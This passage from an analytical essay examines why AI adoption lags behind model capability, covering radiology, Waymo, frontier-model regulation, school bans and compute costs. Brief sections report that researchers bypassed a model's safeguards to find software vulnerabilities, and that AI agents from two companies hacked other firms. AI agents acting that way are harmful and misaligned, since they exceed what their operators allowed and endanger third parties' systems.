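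Costa rejects this explanation. He argues that the leading models now perform almost equally well, so a firm's choice of model is unlikely to decide whether its project succeeds. This may explain why some firms do better than others, but not why most do badly. If every firm has access to similar models and none of those models can do the job, model quality holds all the firms back even though it doesn't account for the differences between them. Costa accepts that model quality may matter more for very small firms, which have simpler data and fewer rules to follow.

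According to the Census figures, the largest American firms are considerably more likely to use AI than small ones. This is also a difficulty for the view that integration is the main obstacle, since small firms have fewer old systems to connect and fewer managers to persuade, and one might therefore expect them to adopt AI first. But large firms can also afford specialists, and a firm can use AI without profiting from it.

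Software engineering fits both explanations. Models are especially good at writing code, but programmers could also integrate them unusually easily because their work was already digital, and they already had automatic tests and routinely reviewed each other's changes. Anthropic is a more informative case. It has ready access to some of the best models and has rebuilt much of its work around them. Wilmers and colleagues report that the company now produces more code per person, closes more sales per salesperson and processes more contracts, but that human attention has become the bottleneck. Better models evidently don't remove the need to reorganize, even at a company with strong reasons to do it quickly.

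The two obstacles are also linked, because a more reliable model needs less checking, which makes it cheaper to integrate and worth giving more authority. Agents may eventually do some of the integration themselves. The most plausible reading is that weak models explain much of the disappointment up to 2024, while integration has since become the larger obstacle for big firms with complicated systems. This reading is tentative because no study has yet followed the same firms through the arrival of the much better models of 2025 and 2026. If model quality was the main limit, such a study should find gains within a year or two of each improvement, even at firms that changed little else. If integration was the main limit, the gains should appear first at firms that had already reorganized, and much later at the rest.

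## Safety requirements, regulation and trust

Even a firm that is ready to use an AI system may have to wait. Someone may need to show that the system is safe, a government may have to permit it, and customers, staff or insurers may still refuse it. These delays have different remedies, though people often blame them all on regulation. If a company builds a model that reads X-rays and spends three years collecting evidence from hospitals that it is safe, a more accurate model or quicker trials would shorten that wait. If a regulator then takes a year to review the evidence, more reviewers would help but a better model would not. If hospitals still don't buy the model because their insurers won't cover its mistakes, someone else has to agree to pay for those mistakes.

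These causes also affect one another. Regulators ask for much of the evidence that a careful company would gather anyway, and one bad accident can both bring new rules and frighten off customers.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had helped bring deep networks into speech recognition, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that the two other AI researchers on stage did not object.

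Capable models arrived quickly, and regulators then authorized many AI devices. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorizations of AI devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through 2025. The FDA granted about two a year until 2015 and 331 in 2025. Radiology accounted for 78% of authorizations since 2023. The FDA's list had 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). These totals include some products more than once, because an updated version may need its own authorization.

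Yet demand for radiologists has grown. American training programs offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and Mousa puts average pay that year at $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025). But its radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, to about 400 radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The US government expects radiology jobs to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, versus 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

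Much of the delay was technical. Most of these models answer a single question about one kind of image, such as whether a chest scan shows lung nodules, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them for a day's work. About 60% of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which make up a minority of scans. The models also make mistakes. A radiologist told Mousa about one that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding, and accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from a different hospital. Yet of the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one.

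The US government approved and paid for breast-screening software before there was good evidence of its effects. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. From 2001 Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 extra per screening for using it, and by 2010 they used it on about 74% of American mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. In another trial, specialists who used such software caught barely half of the cancers, while specialists who read the same films without it caught 68%. Many doctors seem to have assumed that an unmarked film showed no cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

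The FDA sets a higher standard for software that works alone than for software that assists a doctor. Makers of assistive tools must show that their products perform as well as tools already on sale, and a doctor still reads the scan and signs the report. Software that works alone must also recognize and refuse images it can't handle, because a hidden fault could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed. IDx-DR, one of the few such systems on the market, checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It may examine only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with this damage, and it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. Mousa adds that makers need new approval when they retrain a model, so approved products lag behind the best available ones. In 2024 the FDA introduced a way for makers to agree planned changes in advance, but Lee and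 Youn note that nobody has yet measured its effect on authorizations.

Approval doesn't settle who pays for mistakes. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Standard contracts now often cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley has a clause labeled "Absolute AI Exclusion". Hospitals can't afford to let software sign reports if they have no insurance for it.

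Nobody has measured how many years each of these obstacles added. For assistive tools, the main problem seems to have been usefulness, since hundreds of them have been authorized for years. One 2024 estimate put the share of radiologists using any AI at 48%. In a survey the following year, only 19% of respondents who had started testing or using it reported a high degree of success. For software that reads scans without a radiologist, law and insurance are probably now at least as large an obstacle as accuracy. They will matter more as the models improve. Knowable Magazine reported in 2026 that AI already matches or exceeds radiologists' performance.

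Part of Hinton's mistake was unrelated to delay. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images, though those who now work remotely probably spend more. If software did all of the reading and their other work took as long as before, each radiologist could handle about 56% more scans (1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56). Extra demand could absorb that gain. In the US, imaging per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, while digital systems were making scans quicker to read. Hinton has since said he was talking only about image analysis and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

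### Self-driving cars

In March 2004, DARPA offered a prize for a vehicle that could drive itself across about 140 miles of desert, and no entrant got further than eight miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. The 2007 race took place on mock city streets with other traffic. Google started its self-driving project in 2009. The project's successor, Waymo, began charging passengers in the Phoenix area in December 2018, mostly with a safety driver in the car. It opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020.

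Self-driving cars took so long to develop because of unusual events, such as a box falling off a truck, rather than ordinary driving. These events are individually rare but collectively common, and a car has to cope with nearly all of them. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Waymo's two decades of development with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after playing against itself for three hours. Waymo had to test each stage on real roads, where it discovered problems such as its cars honking at one another all night in a crowded parking lot.

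Proving safety is also slow because serious accidents are rare. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles of driving. If self-driving cars were exactly as dangerous, the chance of their covering n miles without a death would be:

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

If a company's cars were as deadly as human drivers, at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, they would have about a 5% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death. The company would therefore have to drive about that far without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were less deadly, and any death would raise the number. Waymo had driven only a million miles without a human driver by early 2023 (Waymo, 2023), far too few to show this. A company thus has to deploy many cars to get the evidence that would justify deploying them. In practice, it can start with injuries, which are far more common than deaths.

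By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. It calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes involving injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer involving serious injury or death. The 82% amounts to 841 fewer crashes, or about 185 instead of about 1,025. These are the company's own figures, and they depend on how it estimates the human crash rate for the same roads. A peer-reviewed study of the first 56 million miles, also by Waymo's researchers, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The human benchmark would have to be badly wrong to explain a gap this large. The cars still have accidents, such as one in Santa Monica where a car braked from 17 to about 6 miles an hour before hitting a child outside a school, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety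 crashes injuries*. The child reported minor injuries, and federal investigators opened a case.

Anyone with the app can now hail a Waymo in more than ten American cities. In Houston and Dallas, the company took riders from a waiting list in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone in August. It is preparing to operate in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and later in London, Munich and Singapore. Waymo's reported total rose from 170 million miles to 220.6 million in the three months to the end of March 2026, or nearly 4 million miles a week. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share is still only about one mile in 16,000. Its growth may have paused, because it was already reporting over 4 million miles a week when its total stood at 170 million.

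Technical work, including proving safety, accounts for most of the thirteen years between the 2007 race and the first public driverless service. Arizona had placed few restrictions on self-driving cars since 2015, so the law did not hold Waymo back in Phoenix. In California, Waymo could not charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until a state commission approved it in August 2023, almost three years after the Phoenix launch. Regulation probably caused only part of that delay, because San Francisco is also a harder place to drive. Regulators can also suspend permission after granting it, as California did in October 2023 when a car operated by Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian.

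Public refusal seems to have been the smallest obstacle so far. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, even though about six in ten American drivers told AAA, a motoring association, in early 2025 that they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. A small service can fill its cars with enthusiasts, so fear may become a bigger obstacle once companies need to attract other riders too.

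### Rules on general AI models

Developers of chatbots and other general models have faced much shorter official delays. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) records that on June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary system for giving the government early access to models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The order gives officials no authority to require a license.

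Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, even inside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it, for defending computer systems. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access to both for everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the ban would also have applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

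The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often, which makes the model slightly less useful. The government let some American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned on July 1, nineteen days after the order.

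OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on June 26, at the government's request. The company said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026). Approval for a broad launch came twelve days later, on July 8. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can no longer treat the government's requests as voluntary, and adds that officials reportedly finalized the new framework in August without publishing it. The Center is a left-leaning critic of the administration, but its description fits the events of that summer.

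Delays of twelve and nineteen days add little to the years that firms spend reorganizing, but the uncertainty may slow adoption more. A firm that had just built its customer service around Fable 5 would have lost the model overnight, with no published rule for when it might return, and might be slower to depend on the next one. Anthropic itself asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. AEI, a free-market research group, opposes vetting before release, arguing that it would slow progress and protect established companies from new competitors.

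The European Union doesn't require approval before release either. Its AI Act has required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand information, test a model, require changes, or have a model restricted or withdrawn (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking further action.

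The first serious test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It is too early to tell whether the new powers will slow releases, but older European rules have delayed some products by months. Google's Bard, for example, reached the European Union in July 2023, four months after the United States and Britain, following questions from Ireland's privacy regulator.

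### Refusing what the law permits

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts stopped students from using generative AI at school, though many could still use it at home. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) announced a one-year moratorium on students' use of generative AI up to eighth grade, which covers nearly 600,000 children, or two thirds of the city's public school students. The moratorium makes exceptions for disabled students, English learners and students in career programs such as computer science. Up to 50,000 high school students can take part in supervised trials, one of which limits them to 15 minutes a week with a reading tool. Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons.

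Los Angeles went further and barred all its students from generative AI for the 2026–27 school year. Until then, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after some training, according to K-12 Dive. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that school board candidates in Chicago have been signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium.

*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) attributes both bans to parents' concern about technology in schools. The bans will be hard to enforce because search engines, translation apps and presentation software now include generative AI. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results, but students can hardly avoid reading them. Supporters told Klein that bans could still push companies to remove the worst features from their products.

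Better evidence might end some of this refusal. Research on AI and learning is mixed, and New York plans to spend the year studying the effects. But Mayor Mamdani also said that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own", and a more capable model doesn't address that objection and might strengthen it.

Distrust doesn't always prevent use. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, run in late 2024 and early 2025, 66% said they used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. People can use a chatbot they don't trust if mistakes do little harm and they can check the answer. Parents and patients often can't check the AI their school or hospital uses, so distrust probably slows adoption by institutions more than by individuals.

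### When rules speed adoption

Some rules and contracts speed up deployment by settling who pays when something goes wrong. Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, promises to compensate clinics for harm from the software's errors if they followed the FDA's conditions. A clinic can then use the software even if its insurer won't cover AI. Waymo is similarly arranging insurance and claims handling with Allianz Partners before it launches in London and Munich. Simpler approval can also speed up adoption, as it did for genetically modified cotton in South Africa. But Medicare's $7 payment sped up the adoption of software that didn't help patients.

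Deploying an AI system too early or too late can hurt people. Second Thoughts quotes Narayanan and Kapoor on a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. More testing beforehand would have been worth the delay. But if Waymo's figures are right, its cars avoid about three injury crashes per million miles, so holding them back longer than necessary also leads to injuries.

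Most uses of AI need no permission. Mousa reports that machines make 94% of content moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Office workers can draft letters with a chatbot that no regulator has approved, and AI companies can usually use a new model in their own research before they release it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where errors are dangerous, AI use lags decades behind innovation, and that safety is a major reason. Their argument fits self-driving cars and may turn out to fit software that reads medical scans on its own. It applies less well to writing, programming and marketing, where people can try a new model the day it comes out.

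## Computing capacity and cost, and which bottleneck binds

People can try a new model on the day it comes out only if its maker has enough chips to run it for them. A model can exist for months and still be too scarce or too expensive for most of the work it could do. In 2026, computing capacity and cost seem to limit programmers and other heavy users most. For ordinary office work, integration and reliability seem to be larger obstacles.

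### Training a model and running it

AI companies need computing power both to train models and to run them. A company trains each model once but uses computing power every time someone asks it a question, as Scientific American explains in *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* The same chips can often do both jobs, so a company that starts training a larger model may have fewer chips left for its customers. A shortage at one company doesn't mean the world has run out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, notes that organizations other than the leading AI companies use much of the world's AI computing power.

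A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, but one read can serve many users at once. The chips also have to read stored results from each user's conversation, which users can't share. Long conversations and large files therefore take up far more capacity.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second Nvidia's newest chips could have generated at the end of 2025 if all of them had run Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. The total is 20 billion with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000, a normal length for a long coding session. An agent working on a big software project can therefore need forty times as much capacity per token generated as a chatbot answering a short question. The estimate assumes that each request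 is processed from scratch, though agents can often reuse earlier calculations.

### How fast capacity is growing

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI's Josh You reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about sixfold in 2023, and sees hints of further slowing that aren't statistically significant.

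Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference arises because chips can improve much more at running models than in raw speed, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief*. But the estimate covers only one year, and a gain from a new generation of chips may not recur every year.

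Demand may be growing even faster than supply. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. At those rates, demand that starts at half of supply would catch up in about eight months. Anthropic had already reduced its customers' quotas at busy times. The demand estimate is weak because it relies mostly on counts of tokens that Google and other companies process, and outsiders don't know how many came from small, cheap models. Use can't outgrow supply for long before prices rise or people switch to smaller models. Epoch AI expects companies to reserve the largest models for valuable work such as coding.

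Five months later, Li and Bye (2026), researchers at the same organization, asked in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* whether there would be too many chips. They calculate that if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. The chips made by then could support revenue of $2.6 to $5.3 trillion at current prices, even if only 20% of their computing power served paying customers. This forecast and the earlier one could both be right, with a shortage in 2026 followed by a glut.

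### How long until there are enough agents

The growth rates can be turned into dates with some rough assumptions. At 35 tokens a second for each agent, Epoch AI's figure of 500 million tokens a second is enough for about 14 million agents at once. If a fifth of that capacity served customers, as Li and Bye assume for later chips, about 3 million agents were available at the end of 2025. Suppose that each does an hour of human work in an hour, and only during office hours. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, so these agents could cover 3% of their work. The time until N agents are available is:

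t = ln(N / N₀) / ln(g)

Here N₀ is the starting number, 3 million, and g is the factor by which capacity grows each year.

| Share of US office work | Agents needed | Years at 2.5-fold growth | Years at 4.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 million | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 50 million | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 100 million | 3.8 | 2.3 |

Computing capacity would be sufficient for half of American office work in early 2029 at the slower rate and in late 2027 at the faster one. The starting number could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but that would move the dates by only 2.5 years at the slower rate and 1.5 at the faster. The estimate of capacity may be too low because agents can work at night and often work faster than people, and because it leaves out older chips, which made up more than half of the world's AI computing power. It could also be too high, since the United States won't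 get all of the world's capacity and the best models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6.

Li and Bye's own projection is a check on the example. They based it on expected shipments of the fast memory that AI chips need, since memory limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports their result as 30 to 170 million agents running leading models at once on chips shipped through 2027. A fifth of that is 6 to 34 million. The example gives 19 million for the end of 2027 at the slower rate and 63 million at the faster, so the slower rate fits the projection better. Delays in building data centers could lower the number.

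The example's most doubtful assumption is that the model stays the same. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of running the best available models through a benchmark was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were getting bigger and reasoning for longer. If the computing power behind each task triples every year while capacity grows 2.5-fold, companies can do fewer such tasks each year. Capacity could then remain scarce for work that needs the newest model, even as it becomes plentiful for tasks that older models could already do.

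### What a finished task costs

The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, another model could do it for 0.04 cents. Prices fell fastest, at 75-fold a year, just after a model first reached a given score. Two years later, the decline had slowed to 4.7-fold a year.

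Other researchers find slower price declines. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025 for models that offered the best combinations of price and score. The declines were nearly half as large when they included all models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 posted prices to estimate the market-wide price of a model of constant quality, and found that it roughly halved each year. When Zhu followed the price of each model over time, as statistical agencies do with software, the fall was only about 10% a year, but that method misses the new, cheaper models that replace old ones.

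These results are less contradictory than they look, since a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model will save far more than one who keeps the same model. But all the quality-adjusted estimates depend on benchmarks. Zhu found that excluding benchmarks whose questions models might have seen in training hardly changed the ranking of models but shifted the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, when the whole decline was 0.73.

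Firms pay for completed work, and Zhu found that the price per task had stopped falling because newer models used so many more tokens. If the price of a token halves but a model uses three times as many, the task costs 50% more. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the improvement on the science test coincided with higher spending. A buyer with a fixed budget would have seen models improve at about half the rate reported in headlines.

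Human checking adds a cost that cheaper computing doesn't reduce. Suppose an agent drafts a report for $2 and an employee whose time costs $60 an hour spends 20 minutes checking it, for a total of $22. A 90% cut in the agent's price lowers the total to $20.20, a saving of 8%. If the same agent sorts emails and nobody checks the results, the firm saves the full 90%. The price of computing therefore matters most for high-volume work that runs without supervision. It also matters for the heaviest individual users. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may use up to $300 of tokens a day, or about $75,000 over 250 working days.

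### Telling the bottlenecks apart

The best evidence about a bottleneck is how much AI adoption changes when it is removed. If weak models are limiting adoption, a better model should raise it within months, even at firms that change nothing else. A price cut should do the same where cost is the problem. Neither will help much at first if firms still have to reorganize, or if the law forbids that use of AI. Comparisons between sectors and countries can also rule out causes, because an obstacle that is equally large in two places can't explain why one of them uses AI more.

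Firms in every sector can buy the same language models at the same prices, yet use is very uneven. In a survey by the programmers' website Stack Overflow, cited by Epoch AI, about 47% of developers used AI daily in mid-2025. Among all American workers, the share was 12% that November. Medicine has been slower than programming. About 48% of radiologists used any AI in 2024, seven years after CheXNet, while developers reached a similar share of daily users less than three years after ChatGPT. That suggests an extra lag of at least four years, though the products differ, and developers who answer a website's survey may be unusually keen on technology.

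Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that use of Codex, OpenAI's agent, was nearly universal inside OpenAI but lower and more uneven at other organizations. Since the product was the same, the quality of the model can't be the only limit on use. But OpenAI's staff probably have more generous access, more skill and a more enthusiastic employer, and this comparison can't separate the effects of these advantages.

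Differences between countries suggest other obstacles. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. ChatGPT had users almost everywhere within days of its launch, and its basic version was free, so poor internet connections, unsupported languages and a lack of office jobs are more plausible explanations than price or model quality. The share of firms using AI varied much less in Yotzov and colleagues' survey of four rich countries, where most firms have good connections.

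Chips may matter more in China. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. According to Stewart, six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. A chip shortage could explain this revenue gap, but so could the decision by many Chinese developers to let people download their models for free.

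Falling prices have had less effect on how many people use AI than on how much computing each of them uses. The share of American work hours that involve generative AI has grown by about a third a year since late 2024. Over roughly the same period, prices for a given ability at least halved each year, capacity more than doubled, and the number of tokens companies processed rose about tenfold a year. If cost had been the main thing keeping office workers from using AI, their hours of use should have grown much faster. Some of the extra tokens were unrelated to work, since Google produces many of them for search summaries.

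Evidence from rule changes is mixed on how much regulation slows deployment. Waymo's ridership grew quickly in the two years around California's approval of paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco, but Waymo was also expanding in other cities. Arizona's loose rules had not made the technology ready sooner, so regulation seems to have become a bottleneck only once the cars worked. Payment can also affect deployment, as with the mammogram software that Medicare subsidized.

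Mathematics is the clearest example of what a better model can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution. Mathematicians can adopt a model without getting permission or reorganizing a company. The share most likely rose because models became good enough for their work, although some mathematicians may just have become more willing to admit using them. Similarly, Johnston and colleagues found that Codex's active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development.

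No comparable jump appeared across American workplaces as a whole, where the share of workers using generative AI rose by only 1.8 percentage points in the spring. Slow integration could explain that, but the models also still fall short. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models in October 2026 on Epoch's own tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standards Epoch expects of people. The best two models averaged 65%, which is too low for a firm to rely on them without supervision.

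### A ranking by type of use

No single bottleneck limits the whole economy. The table gives the most likely order for seven uses in late 2026.

| Type of use | Largest bottleneck | Next largest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional chatbot use in rich countries | Finding tasks where it helps | Trust | Moderate |
| Chatbot use in poor countries | Internet access and skills | Language | Low |
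| Programming with agents | Time to direct and check them | Capacity and price | Moderate |
| Automating processes in large firms | Integration | Reliability | Moderate |
| Reading medical scans without a doctor | Law and insurance | Evidence of accuracy | Low |
| Driverless taxis | Proving safety in new places | Permission | Moderate |
| Students' use in schools | Permission | Evidence of benefit | High |

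In programming, which bottleneck matters most may depend on the employer. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding, from a study of its own staff, that agents spent 80% of each interactive session idle, waiting for a person to answer. More chips wouldn't shorten that wait. But Anthropic's employees may have unusually good access to computing power, and capacity would matter more to a programmer elsewhere who runs out of quota by mid-afternoon.

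The entry for large firms is the most important for the economy, but it rests on indirect evidence. Computing capacity ranks low as a bottleneck for these firms partly because so few have handed whole processes to agents. If many firms finish integrating at about the same time, their demand could rise faster than manufacturers can make chips, and computing power would become the bottleneck for office work too.

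## Whether capable AI will shorten its own lag

People had to fit every earlier technology into the jobs and systems around it. A capable AI agent might do much of that work itself, in which case AI's lag would be shorter than those measured for steamships or personal computers. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect integration to take decades, because they think the main delays come from people and institutions.

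### The argument for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI's effects will build up slowly, however quickly the models improve. They don't mean that AI will matter little, since they count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is a reason to accept or reject their view.

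One argument for a long lag starts from the difference between passing a test and doing a job. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, and lawyers need many skills that are harder to test. This difference supports a long lag only while models stay unreliable at real work, and the argument already looks weaker for programming than it did in 2025.

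Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI has to learn many jobs by doing them, for reasons that Second Thoughts lists. Much of what employees know is unwritten, and some is secret or protected by privacy rules. Nobody can find out in a laboratory how an untested drug affects patients or how a new tax affects an economy, and societies rightly limit experiments on people. Each improvement may therefore have to wait until the previous version has been in use for a while. If a system needs six rounds of improvement and each requires four years of use, it will take 24 years to mature, even if the engineering takes almost no time.

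The case for decades rather than years depends heavily on this premise, which is also the most disputed. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, and Narayanan debated it in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025. Cotra thought AI companies were hoping that skills learned in games and simulations would transfer to messier work. To illustrate, she suggested that 10 million attempts at video games might cut the real examples an AI needs to become a lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. If law firms could supply a million usable examples a year, the wait would fall from ten years to about four days. Narayanan agreed that transfer on this scale would count against his view, but he expected much of the learning to require deployment.

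theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, proposes a simpler way around the problem, which is to pay people to record themselves working and train the next model on the recordings. That could capture a lot of unwritten knowledge. It would be harder on a hospital ward, where patients would have to agree, and no recording of current practice can reveal what an untried treatment does.

The remaining premise is that organizations change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from not modernizing it is obvious. Reforms like this need many parties to act together, so one manager can't carry them out alone. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up steps that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation and other outside constraints prevent changes to the slow ones.

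The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) made a related argument in February 2026. Its strategist Frank Flight, responding to a popular scenario written as if in June 2028, in which AI had pushed American unemployment to 10.2%, wrote that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption" (Fortune, 2026). AI that helps to improve itself might improve faster and faster, but a firm that wants to use it still needs chips, electricity, regulators' approval and a new way of working. Rapid automation would also raise the price of computing, and firms would stop replacing people wherever computing cost more than wages.

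Flight is right that AI self-improvement doesn't imply fast adoption, but it doesn't imply slow adoption either. The speed depends on whether the improving AI gets better at the work that holds adoption back. Price does limit adoption, as he argues, but that limit will loosen because the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly. He also relied on surveys showing that daily use of AI at work was stable, but these are better evidence about the models of 2025 than about self-improving ones.

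The best support for expecting a long lag is that steam power, electrification and computing all took decades to change how economies worked. But people did the integrating then, so these cases don't show how long integration takes when the technology does part of it.

### The argument that agents integrate themselves

Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around the electric motor. An AI agent could, in principle, adapt to the firm instead, more like a new employee, so the firm wouldn't have to redesign the job first. The agent could log in to the programs that clerks already use, read the manuals, ask colleagues about exceptions, and write software to reconcile two databases with conflicting records. Once one agent had learned the firm's procedures, the firm could copy it, whereas each human recruit has to learn them anew.

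Today's agents don't learn a job this well. Cotra thinks they mainly lack the ability to notice their own mistakes and to learn from a few examples. If she is right, reliability could improve quickly across many jobs once models reach human level at both, without huge amounts of data for each job. Narayanan thinks reliability is more likely to improve slowly, but he accepts that his argument doesn't make this logically necessary.

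An agent that takes over an existing job may bring only part of the possible gain, as an electric motor did in a factory that kept its old drive shafts. But wages are a much larger cost for most firms than power was for a factory, so a straight replacement could save a lot of money from the start. The bigger gains from reorganizing the work would still come later, unless agents turned out to be good at reorganizing too.

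A simple formula shows how much time agents could save. Suppose a deployment takes L years, a share s of that time is cognitive work that agents can do, and they do it k times as fast as people. If the steps follow one another, the new lag is:

L′ = L × (1 − s + s/k)

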